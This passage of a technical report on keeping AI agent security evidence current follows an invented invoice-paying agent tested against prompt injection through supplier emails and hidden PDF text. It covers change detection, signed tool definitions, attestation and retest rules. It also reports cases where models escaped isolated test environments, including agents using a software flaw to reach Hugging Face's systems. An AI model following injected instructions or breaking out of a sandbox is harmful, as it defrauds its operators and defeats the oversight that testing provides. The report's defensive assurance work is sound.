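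The scorecard measures what providers disclose publicly, not what they do, so it doesn't show how many silent updates took place. A provider with a low score may rarely change its models, or may tell its customers about changes privately.

### Detecting a change from outside

A can get some evidence without the provider's help by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the responses. Responses vary by chance, so A needs a statistical test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses: that the model's parameters are the same as at the start, or that they have changed. The test should raise few false alarms, miss few real changes and cost little.

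One way to keep the cost down is to use prompts on which the model is almost undecided. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an existing method, B3IT, that searches for such "border inputs", where two or more possible next words (strictly, tokens) are nearly tied. If only two words are in contention and their scores inside the model differ by d, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

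1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. In a tie, d is zero and each word appears half the time. If an update moves d to 0.2, the favoured word's share rises only to 55% at a temperature of 1, and A would need roughly 1,600 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. At a temperature of 0.1, the share rises to 88%, and about 20 responses from each version would be enough.

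B3IT needs a new set of border inputs for each service. *Behavioral Fingerprints* instead proposes a fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model, and it also limits false alarms from repeated checks. If A ran a standard test at the 5% level every day for a month, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 79%, assuming independent tests. The proposed system uses e-values, which average at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. A multiplies each new e-value into a running product. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long A keeps checking.

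A different test is designed to detect hosts that secretly substitute another model for some requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that honest hosts serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so there isn't one correct pattern of responses to compare against. Their method met its criterion for false alarms on all 26 honest services, which covered two model families, and needed a few hundred requests to detect substitution in 10% of requests. Scoring takes a few minutes on the auditor's own hardware and presumably requires a copy of the model, which customers of closed models don't have.

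Even 10% can matter for security. If the substitute had an attack success rate of 20%, A's overall rate would rise from 3% to 4.7%. E1, with its 200 emails, could easily miss a rise of that size.

These tests can all show that responses have changed, but not what changed in the system or whether security is worse. Chauvin and colleagues note that a different graphics processor or compiler setting can alter responses too. Such a change may be harmless, but Leong found that after a server restart, one open model went from following an attack in every run to never following it.

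The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. A provider could retrain a model and change how it treats instructions hidden in emails while hardly affecting its answers to ordinary questions. A should therefore include some of E1's emails in its regular checks. These checks compare the service with its own past behavior, so they can't show that the model was the one in the provider's published evaluation when the checks began.

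Contracts can also limit such checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or contain wider limits on competitive use that might cover it. These clauses are unlikely to be aimed at A's checks on its own agent, but an insurer that wanted to publish comparisons would need legal advice.

### Signed tool definitions

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools to the agent and sends it a definition of each one, including its name, description and input fields.

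In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the complete public registry of MCP servers in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contains tool definitions, because the registry has no place for them. A customer therefore can't use the registry to check whether a tool's definition has changed.

The registry records each server's general description, software packages and network addresses. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had a change in at least one of these, and 40.6% had a change that left every identifier the same. The second figure may overstate the problem, because about nine in ten of those servers had a rewritten description, and many of the rewrites may be trivial.

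The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are a more serious concern. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

Kraishan's automated scan covered 14,353 servers but recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. It found no overt hidden instructions in any server's tool descriptions, though it couldn't detect disguised instructions.

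*ETDI* (2025), short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, proposes that operators sign each tool definition with a private key and that the agent's software check the signature with the matching public key. Any change to the tool's functions, input fields or permissions requires a new signed version, and the software asks the user to approve that version before the agent can use the tool. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe a variant of this scheme with a registry that stores the public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes.

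A valid signature proves that the definition came from someone who holds the key and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the tool's code is unchanged. If the operator of A's PDF reader starts extracting a hidden text layer, the definition may stay the same and its signature would still be valid. ETDI also includes a hash of the tool's interface in the signed definition, but the interface describes which requests the tool accepts, not everything it does with them. A dishonest operator, or a thief with the operator's key, can also sign a harmful definition. Finally, the scheme relies on users to read approval requests, which they often don't.

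Even before operators adopt signatures, A can hash every tool definition when it runs E1 and have the harness refuse any definition whose hash is different. Kraishan recommends a similar measure for network addresses and software packages, in which the customer's software records the first ones it receives and reports any deviation. Pinning a package also pins that part of the code if A runs the tool on its own servers, but for a remote tool A can pin only what the operator sends it.

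### Bills of materials

A bill of materials extends this from tools to the whole deployment. It lists every component with its version and, where possible, its hash. A can hash its harness code, system prompt, payment rules and tool definitions, but it can record only the snapshot identifier for the hosted model. For the operating context, it can hash a copy of the mailbox and the agent's memory on the day of the test, but the copy will be out of date when the next email arrives.

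A can hash the complete list to get a short identifier for the configuration and attach it to the results of E1. If A signs and dates the list, it can later show which files it recorded and whether its current files match them.

This makes it easy to detect a change but not to judge its importance. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the identifier, just as removing the payment limit would. The list also doesn't prove that it is complete or that the running system uses the listed files. For example, if the harness fetches extra instructions from a web page when it starts, a list of A's own files won't include them.

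### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is meant to show what a machine is actually running. It depends on a processor with a secret signing key that the machine's owner can't extract, and it works in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. For a hosted model, that software would in turn check the hash of the model's weights.
2. A customer who wants proof sends the machine a random number.
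3. The processor signs the hash and the random number together. The number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one that the evaluator published alongside the test results.

If the hashes match, the machine loaded the same software that the evaluator tested. A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, so the provider wouldn't have to disclose its model. This could close the gap that left all nine providers at zero on the scorecard, but only if the measured software included the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules as well as the model.

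A provider could attest one machine and send A's requests to another. Software can prevent this by tying the encryption key for A's connection to the attestation. Even then, A has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Attestation of the model's server also does not cover remote tools or the contents of A's mailbox. The technique is established for ordinary servers but largely untested as a way of binding security results to a complete agent deployment.

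Even a perfect attestation wouldn't make the tested software secure. It would only show that E1's 3% still describes the model being served.

### An evidence record for the invoice agent

Evidence linking a test to the running system is useful to the insurer only if the record also states what the test measured. *Evaluation Cards*, a project that analysed 101,843 results for 5,816 models, reports that leaderboards, research papers and company blogs use incompatible formats and omit information readers need to interpret the scores.

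Two proposed formats cover most of what an agent's record would need to include. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 reporting criteria, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of test items, the grading method and the uncertainty of the result. They wrote the standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities but expect it to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity. The criteria cover how well a test is reported, so a badly designed test can still meet all of them.

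*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. An audit card records who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also lists "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which readers should no longer rely on the result. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each heading. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated but only 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

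The table combines these formats with a bill of materials to make a record for E1. The details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry for E1 | What supports the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An injected instruction gets A's agent to pay the attacker in fewer than 5% of attempts | The result in the next row |
| Result | 6 of 200 attempts, or 3% (95% interval 1.1% to 6.4%) | Full logs of all 200 attempts |
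| Model | Snapshot identifier | The provider's word |
| Harness | Hash of the code and system prompt | A's files, which an auditor can hash again |
| Tools | Hashes of three tool definitions | The definitions; for the code of the two outside tools, the operators' word |
| Policy | $5,000 limit; approval above $1,000 | Hash of the settings file; E2 for the limit |
| Operating context | Invoice mailbox and agent memory on the test date | Hash of a stored copy |
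| Attacks | 200 fixed emails, each sent once | Hash of the email set |
| Definition of success | Payment to the account named in the email | Records of the test bank |
| Safeguards exercised | None: every test payment was below $1,000 | Payment logs |
| Ordinary work completed | Not measured | None |
| Testers | Two of A's own engineers | A's word |
| No longer reliable after | A change to any of the five components | Comparison with the hashes above, where they exist |

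The completed record shows some weaknesses that the 3% alone would hide. The interval extends to 6.4%, so the evidence doesn't fully support A's claim. A could run a larger test or claim only that the rate is below 7%. All the test payments were too small to need approval, so E1 doesn't show what would happen if an attacker asked for $4,000. A also has no figure for how many genuine invoices the agent paid correctly.

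The insurer can also use the third column to decide where to direct its questions. An auditor can check the harness entry in minutes, but the model entry is only as reliable as the provider's records. Company B would have a harder time because it rents its harness and can't hash the code unless the vendor provides it.

### What agent developers publish

Few developers publish anything close to such a record. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

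| What the Index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Report results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Have a safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Disclose no results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Have no public information on third-party testing | 23 |

The four agents with their own safety reports are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although one case study in the same paper counts only two. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model. Most other developers build on one of these companies' models, and a published evaluation of that model doesn't cover the harness and tools the developer has added. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, so their tools can change in the ways Kraishan measured.

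According to the Index, an outside company has penetration-tested HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot publishes neither the method nor the results. Breeze also selects among OpenAI's models automatically. A customer such as Company B that tried to fill in the record above might therefore have nothing to enter for the harness test and no fixed entry for the model.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its web requests. A signature lets a website confirm which service sent a request, but not which version of the agent sent it or which security tests apply to that version.

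The Index relies on public documents, so it may miss tests that companies share privately with customers. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them gave substantive comments. The figures also predate the agents released in 2026.

### When the test itself was faulty

A record that identifies the agent correctly can still be misleading if the test environment was faulty. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that models had reached real systems during security tests in supposedly isolated environments. According to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such cases. OpenAI disclosed another in a test conducted by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers disclosed all resulted from the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and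 notified those affected.

Anthropic's review shows that a company with detailed logs can search them for runs that reached outside systems. But to find every run that used the faulty environment, the evaluator needs a record of which version of the environment each run used. Without one, it has to reconstruct the history from whatever logs remain. Many runs in the faulty environment may have caused no incident, yet their results may still be unreliable because the environment didn't work as the testers believed.

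The SC Media commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a receipt. For each run, the evaluator would record:

- the version of the test environment or harness
- the network access that was actually in effect
- the list of systems that the test was allowed to target
- the configuration of the model and its safeguards
- whether the environment was shared with other customers
- the date, and a reference to the stored evidence.

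The commentary also recommends two contract terms. The first would require the evaluator to notify a customer of any serious fault in an environment the customer's runs had used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The second would let the customer ask the evaluator to check the customer's past runs against the faulty version and report the result.

Suppose A had hired an evaluator for E1 and later learned that one version of its simulated mailbox had cut off long emails. If the receipts show that 80 of the 200 attempts used that version, A can discard those and keep the other 120. If four of the six successful attacks were among the 120, the attack success rate is 3.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 8.3%. This estimate is less precise than the original but still usable. Without receipts, A would have to discard all 200 attempts or guess which were sound.

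A receipt is only as reliable as the measurements it records. In the OpenAI case, the test instructions told the model it had no internet access, but it did. A receipt copied from the instructions would have repeated the mistake, so the evaluator has to test the network from inside the environment and record the result. Ahmed and Abbas's records were wrong in the same way, because they listed attack texts that the models never received.

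Receipts would also help less with previously unknown software flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents used one to break out of an isolated internal test and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No setting was wrong, so a list of settings wouldn't have revealed the problem. The list could help afterwards only if it included the version of the flawed software, which would let OpenAI find other tests that had relied on that version. The proposal for receipts comes from an opinion column, which mentions no evaluator that has adopted it.

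## Which changes make earlier evidence invalid?

According to the last line of its evidence record, E1 is no longer reliable once any of the five components changes. If Company A took that literally, it would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier sent an email, because the mailbox is part of the operating context. Company A needs a more selective rule, and the table compares four possible ones.

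| Rule | Main cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Retest everything after any change | Every test, for every update | A spends most of its effort on changes that don't matter |
| Retest on fixed dates | A predictable number of tests each year | A relies on outdated evidence until the next date |
| Retest when measured behaviour moves | Constant monitoring, plus a retest after each alarm | A misses changes in anything it doesn't monitor |
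| Retest only what depends on the change | An accurate record of dependencies | A keeps evidence that depended on the change in a way nobody recorded |

### Retesting everything, or by the calendar

If each of A's components changes twice, retesting everything takes 2,000 malicious emails, 500 requests to the payment server, 10,000 log checks and 400 planted errors. The repetition would also spoil E4, because approvers who keep finding planted errors will start to look for them, and the test will no longer measure how carefully they normally work.

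Companies can reduce retesting by limiting both the changes that trigger it and the number of tests they run. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, frozen set of tests that covers core workflows and past failures. The tests run automatically after a change to the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the way the system ranks retrieved documents, or a large part of the document collection. This list of triggers omits tools and access rules, so a company that used it for an agent would not retest after an update to the agent's PDF reader.

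Testing on fixed dates is easier to plan, and A doesn't need to be told about changes. But if A tests every 90 days and a harmful change happens at a random time, the change goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. A also repeats tests when nothing has changed.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that the interval between tests should depend on how fast the evidence loses its value, not on calendar convention. As an illustration, they write confidence in a decision as

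C(t) = C₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here C₀ is the confidence at time t₀, when the evidence was fresh, and λ is the rate of decay. The owner retests when confidence falls to a threshold set in advance. If A starts at 95% and its threshold is 80%, the owner retests after 17 days at a decay rate of 1% per day, or after 172 days at 0.1% per day.

Srivastava and Sah caution that the exponential form is "illustrative rather than derived", and that real decay is often sudden and doesn't always go in one direction. In the long run, the formula takes confidence to zero, which conflicts slightly with their expectation that confidence returns to what it would be with no evidence.

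Evidence about an agent probably usually becomes invalid suddenly, as Leong's results for successive OpenAI models suggest. A test result that was accurate the day before the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have been badly wrong a day later.

The exponential curve makes more sense as the probability that no important change has happened yet. If such changes reach A at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance that none has arrived is 61% after 30 days and 22% after 90. The formula is useful for changes that A can't detect, such as silent updates, but unnecessary when A knows that its provider has just replaced the model.

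### Retesting when behaviour moves

A can instead run fixed prompts regularly and retest when the responses change. This can reveal an undisclosed update, but only after the new version has started handling A's payments. The checks also provide little evidence about enforced controls. If someone removes the $5,000 limit, the agent will go on paying $300 invoices, so its measured behaviour won't change.

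Abraham and Bucknall propose a system of triggers for model providers that combines measured behaviour with a record of changed parts.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Behavioural drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
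| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Only the capability trigger requires a full evaluation. An update that made a model more likely to follow instructions in emails might set off only the drift trigger, unless the safety tests included prompt injection. A would then get a documentation update and have to decide for itself whether to repeat E1.

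The component trigger would help A more, because A can't retest after a change that nobody reports. Eight of the nine providers in the study publish release notes or changelogs, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document how behaviour changed between versions.

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts. Rotating the prompts, or giving outside testers private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal also suits hosted models better than open ones, which anyone can download and modify.

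### Tracing a change to the claims it affects

To retest only what depends on a change, A needs to know how its evidence, claims and components are connected. Safety engineers have long recorded these connections in assurance cases. An assurance case consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. When something changes, engineers identify the evidence and assumptions it affects, then follow the argument up to the claims that depend on them.

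One claim in A's case is that no single payment by the agent exceeds $5,000. The argument is that every payment goes through the payment server, which refuses anything above that limit. E2 supports the premise that the server refuses larger payments, and a review of the agent's tools supports the premise that the agent has no other way to make a payment.

Suppose the operator of the supplier lookup adds a feature that sends instant refunds through a different bank interface. E2 is still sound because the payment server still refuses large payments, but the argument no longer supports the claim, which may now be false. If A had recorded only that E2 depends on the payment server, it would have seen no reason to act.

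The main objection to using an assurance case is that agents change too fast for people to maintain it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, writes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and a change process that people manage. Agents strain all three assumptions because their prompts, tools and models keep changing, and AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. Dykstra concludes that assurance cases are still among the most important tools available but need to become more dynamic. How to detect that a change has invalidated evidence and how to find the affected claims remain largely unspecified.

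Several proposals automate part of the work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes Cârlan and colleagues' idea of dynamic safety cases, in which software links claims to live measurements and helps people revise the case as the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes tagging parts of an assurance case with the expected cost of regenerating their evidence. After a change, engineers start with the parts marked in advance as needing later evidence or monitoring. Automation can handle low-impact claims while people concentrate on high-stakes ones.

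Automation helps most where software can measure what a claim depends on. A program can detect that the hash of the payment settings has changed, but it may not detect that adding a refund feature to a supplier lookup has turned it into a payment tool.

### The Evidence Validity Register

*R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) has the most detailed rules for when evidence about an agent becomes invalid. R-BED is a method for deciding whether an organisation may run a particular AI system. *The AI Evaluability Gap* also seems to have Srivastava as its first author, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

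The Evidence Validity Register is the part that deals with change. It has one record for each piece of evidence. The table lists the fields in a record, with invented entries for E1. The claim uses a limit of 7% because E1's interval was too wide to support the original 5%.

| Field | Entry for E1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | An injected instruction gets the agent to pay the attacker in fewer than 7% of attempts |
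| Supporting test and traces | The injection test, with logs of all 200 attempts |
| Configuration pins | Versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and monitoring |
| Tested operating conditions | Invoice mailbox only; every test payment below $1,000 |
| Date of the evidence | 1 March |
| Owner | A's head of security |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 1.1% to 6.4% |
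| Review-by date and optional hard expiry | 1 June; 1 September |
| Invalidation triggers | A new model version, or a successful real attack |
| Required reassessment | Repeat E1 on the current configuration |
| Authorisation dependency | A's permission to run the agent relies on this record |
| Declared component dependencies | Model, harness and PDF reader: critical. Approval rules: relevant |

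The review-by date can't be earlier than the date of the evidence, and the expiry date can't be earlier than the review-by date. Claims about severe or irreversible harm must have invalidation triggers.

Each record declares which components the evidence depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone classes the change as a patch, minor or major. The effect on the evidence then follows from a table of defaults, which organisations may make stricter:

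| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means the owner only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, but it can still support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports the claim at all.

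Srivastava adds rules for the cases that the table doesn't settle:

- Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, every change larger than a patch triggers a retest, because nobody can show that the evidence is unaffected.
- A claim goes back to "unresolved" when its evidence becomes invalid. If the evidence only needs a retest, the claim keeps its status until the deadline but can't justify giving the agent more authority.
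- When evidence behind an authorisation needs a retest or becomes invalid, the person responsible must review the authorisation.
- An authorisation can't outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it relies on.
- A claim about severe or irreversible harm needs at least one record in the register, and expired evidence can't support it.
- The register doesn't model many small patches adding up. Organisations should set their own limit on cumulative change.

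Stricter claims require more trials at each retest. Under Srivastava's one-sided bounds, 29 trials without a failure are enough to support an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate, but a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Organisations with strict claims therefore save the most trials by avoiding unnecessary retests.

### A synthetic refund agent

Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds, using invented test results. In the first round, hidden instructions led the agent to attempt an excessive refund in 3 of 20 cases. None of 25 forced attempts went through, but the upper bound on the success rate was 13.7%, above the 10% limit chosen in advance, so the claim that the server rejects excessive refunds stayed unresolved. After the company added an independent server-side check, none of 60 attempts went through and the upper bound fell to 6.0%,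 so the claim was supported.

The example then applies four changes to four evidence records. A patch to the system prompt affects none of them. A minor change to the control that limits access to customer accounts triggers one retest. A minor model update triggers one retest and one review. A major model update invalidates one record, triggers one retest and one review, and does not affect the fourth record.

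The major update invalidates one record, the test of excessive refunds. Srivastava declares the model a critical dependency of that evidence, although the claim is that the server rejects such refunds whatever the model writes. If the testers sent their requests straight to the server, as A did in E2, a new model couldn't have changed the result. The table worked as designed, but a questionable declaration would have made the company repeat a test unnecessarily.

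The example can't show whether people would declare dependencies correctly, because Srivastava chose its declarations to reproduce results that an earlier specification had reported. Srivastava states that none of the proposed elements, including the register, "has been empirically validated". The public software package doesn't implement the register, although a separate script reproduces the example. Srivastava leaves seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams could maintain the records at an acceptable cost.

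### Applying the register to E1 to E4

A can apply the table to three changes. The provider releases a major model update. The operator of the PDF reader starts extracting a hidden text layer, which A classifies as a minor change. A then raises the threshold for human approval from $1,000 to $1,100 and calls this a patch to its policy.

The table below shows the dependency A would plausibly declare, followed by the result. These declarations are judgements, and another company might make different ones.

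| Evidence | Major model update | Minor change to PDF reader | Policy patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, injection test | Critical: invalid | Critical: retest | Relevant: no effect |
| E2, payment limit | None: no effect | None: no effect | Critical: review |
| E3, log audit | None: no effect | None: no effect | None: no effect |
| E4, human approval | Relevant: retest | Relevant: review | Critical: review |

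The model update invalidates E1 because the 3% measures how the old model handled the emails. It doesn't affect E2 or E3, since neither the payment server nor the logging software relies on the model. E4 needs a retest because the new model writes the payment requests that the approvers read. If A had declared the model a peripheral dependency of E4, a review would have been enough.

The PDF reader can now pass text to the model that people can't see on the page. This hidden text is an obvious place to put malicious instructions, so A has to repeat E1. For E4, a reviewer should find out whether the approvers see the original invoice or only the text the PDF reader extracts from it.

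After the policy patch, the reviewer of E2 only has to confirm that the $5,000 limit hasn't changed. The reviewer of E4 should note that invoices between $1,000 and $1,100 no longer reach an approver, so E4 doesn't cover them. E1 isn't affected because all its test payments were below $1,000.

Retesting everything after these three changes would take 600 malicious emails, 150 payment requests, 3,000 log checks and 120 planted errors. With the register, A sends 400 malicious emails, plants 40 errors and does three reviews. It doesn't have to repeat E2 or E3, but it still runs two-thirds of the injection tests.

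### Everything the model reads

These savings hold only if A has declared E1's dependencies correctly. Leong found that removing a tool could change an agent's behaviour even when the agent had no reason to call it. Evidence about behaviour therefore depends on everything the model reads, including the system prompt, every tool's description and outputs, old emails and saved notes.

It is also hard to predict whether such a change will improve or worsen results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from question-answering agents. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons with one harness and rose in three of four with another. In one case, correct attempts at a set of mathematics problems rose from 104 to 116 out of 120, while the number of problems solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. These tests measured accuracy,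 not security, and the agents also lost the use of the tools. But the results give little reason to assume that removing tools will make an agent safer without otherwise changing its behaviour.

If A declares every source of text a critical dependency of E1, any minor change to one of them triggers a retest. Of the ten updates in the earlier example, A could avoid rerunning E1 for at most two, the policy updates, and only if the model never reads the rules. The register prevents more retests of enforced controls, because their dependencies are few enough to list, than of injection tests, which A would still have to rerun after nearly every update.

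People can also guess wrongly about what a change affects. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of agents that repair code, describes a similar problem. Most of these agents ask a language model which existing tests are relevant to a repair, instead of analysing the code's dependencies. The agent may reject a correct repair if the model picks irrelevant tests, or accept a repair that breaks something if the model omits relevant ones. For an agent like A's, program analysis cannot identify which sentence in a prompt will affect the response to a malicious email.

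A partial solution is to compare the model's inputs instead of relying on declarations. *Chronicle* (2026) tests changes to an agent's code by replaying recorded runs. New code runs at chosen points, and the recording supplies everything else, including the model's responses. On six recorded failures, full replays made no calls to the model and reproduced each run identically 20 times.

A could replay the logs of E1 through an updated harness and compare the text that the harness prepares for the model with the recorded text. If the model hasn't changed and the text is identical at every step, the harness update can't have changed how the model responds to those emails. A missing tool description would show up even if nobody had declared it as a dependency. Chronicle checks only the number of calls at each replayed point, so A would have to add a check that compares their content. The method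 can't show how the model would respond to different text, so A would still need a live test if the text differs.

The live test can start with a sample. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divides a large set of tests into groups of similar cases, runs a few cases from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely the new version is to do worse on them than the old one. The tester then runs the highest-ranked groups in full. This ranking found the affected groups better than a random order did, but Muse and colleagues tested it on software repair, not on attacks.

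For E1, such a sample would reveal a large jump but not a small rise. If A sends ten emails from a group whose true success rate has risen to 20%, the chance of at least one success is 89%. If the rate is still 3%, the chance is 26%, so a single success doesn't show that anything has changed.

### Small changes that add up

The table of defaults treats each change separately. Under these defaults, a patch to a relevant component has no effect on the evidence, and neither do fifty in a row, even though together they may change the component substantially. This problem is worst for the operating context, which changes a little with every email.

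Suppose each of ten patches raises the attack success rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 3% to 8%. If A compared each version only with the one before, repeating E1 after every patch wouldn't reveal the trend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 3.5%, A would need about 20,000 emails per version. Detecting the whole rise from 3% to 8% takes about 320 per version. A should therefore compare each new version with the last one it accepted after a full test.

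Srivastava recommends a limit on cumulative change but doesn't suggest a number. The fifth patch since the last full test might count as a minor change, for example, though five is arbitrary. A hard expiry date also sets a limit, because it forces a retest however small the changes have been. This makes expiry dates useful even with an accurate record of dependencies.

### Who decides that an update is minor?

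Srivastava doesn't define a patch, a minor change or a major change, although the classification decides whether A repeats a test. The terms are familiar from software version numbers, but providers choose those numbers for their own reasons. A provider has an interest in describing an update as minor, because customers who expect a lot of retesting may delay the upgrade. A also has an interest in classifying updates as minor, because it pays for the tests.

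Official terms don't establish which changes invalidate earlier evidence either. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks refer to "material" or "substantial" changes but rarely tie these words to measurable changes in behaviour.

Even an honest classification can mislead, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In Leong's tests, a few extra words in a stored record sharply raised the rate of harmful deletions. Similarly, adding one zero to A's payment limit, an enforced control, would raise it from $5,000 to $50,000. If A called this a patch, the table would require only a review of E2. A careful reviewer would notice the extra zero, but nobody can tell by reading a changed prompt whether E1 still holds.

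A could measure the size of a change, as in Abraham and Bucknall's capability and drift triggers. It would run a small set of injection tests after every update and use the results to decide whether to repeat E1 in full. This makes the classification less subjective, but it requires some tests after every change, which the classification was supposed to avoid.

A simpler approach is to base the default on what A can inspect. A can't inspect a hosted model, so it could treat any change to one as major unless the provider shows otherwise. A can compare its own settings files and class each change by what it allows the agent to do, rather than by how much text changed. Someone who doesn't pay for the retest, such as the insurer, could approve any exception.

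A can also check whether its register works. Dykstra suggests deliberately introducing changes, such as an altered prompt or a new tool permission, and measuring "invalidation latency", the time the organisation takes to recognise that earlier evidence no longer applies. For example, A could change one tool description in a test copy of its agent without telling the owner of E1. If, a week later, nobody has marked E1 for a retest, the register is missing a dependency or nobody is checking it.

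## What may an agent do while its evidence is out of date?

Even if the owner of E1 marks it for a retest at once, Company A has no new result until the retest finishes. Suppose that at 2 am on a Tuesday, the provider puts a new model behind the name that A's agent uses. A notices at 8 am that day and finishes repeating E1 at 5 pm on Wednesday. For 39 hours the agent reads suppliers' emails with a model that nobody at A has tested, and A knows this for the last 33 of them.

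Mirto and colleagues want evidence to come with explicit expiry conditions that specify which changes invalidate it, which monitoring signals count as a warning, and how much to retest. Those conditions would help A decide what to do about E1, but A also has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime.

### Stop, continue or narrow

A can stop the agent until E1 is finished. This prevents fraud through the agent, but no supplier gets paid for 33 hours unless people take over the work. A can also let the agent continue until a deadline, as the Evidence Validity Register allows for evidence that needs a retest. The expected loss per attempt then stays at $150 if the new model resists attacks as well as the old one did, but could rise to as much as $5,000 if it doesn't.

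The third option is to continue with narrower permissions. A doesn't know the new attack success rate, but it can't exceed 100%, so a limit of $150 per payment keeps the expected loss per attempt at or below $150. Larger payments can go to the approvers, who missed 15% of the planted errors in E4. If they do no worse now, a limit of $1,000 on approved payments gives the same bound, because 15% of $1,000 is $150. In the interim, A would pay up to $150 automatically, pay up to $1,000 with approval, and hold anything larger. A would also need a cap on the total, since a hijacked agent could split one payment into many. The approvers would have more requests to read than they had in E4, so they might miss a larger share of errors.

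A may also be able to go back to the old model if the provider still offers it as a snapshot. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their own programs, recommends running a fallback that currently passes its tests while the search for a better version continues. The old model's earlier pass covers only the conditions of that test, so if the PDF reader also changed last week, the old model needs a new test too.

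A's other evidence, E2 and E3, is still good, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues against letting it make up for the missing result. Under the paper's proposed "runtime assurance contract", an action needs to pass every mandatory check, and an unknown result blocks it just as a failure does. If a required reviewer isn't available, the action waits or stops, and the system never approves it automatically.

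Zabolotnii compared this rule with a weighted risk score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. With the example weights, the score let through 56 of the 63 planted faults that it should have blocked. When tuned in hindsight, it matched the mandatory checks in every case. But Zabolotnii proves that the two rules are certain to agree only if the threshold for blocking is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one warning sign then blocks the action, however good the other results are.

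### Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization

The most detailed proposal for narrowing permissions comes from Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. The system, ACCA for short, recalculates an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them changes. It works in five steps:

1. A piece of evidence counts only if it is valid and applicable. After the model update, E1 is still a sound record of how the old model behaved, so it is valid, but it doesn't apply to the new model.
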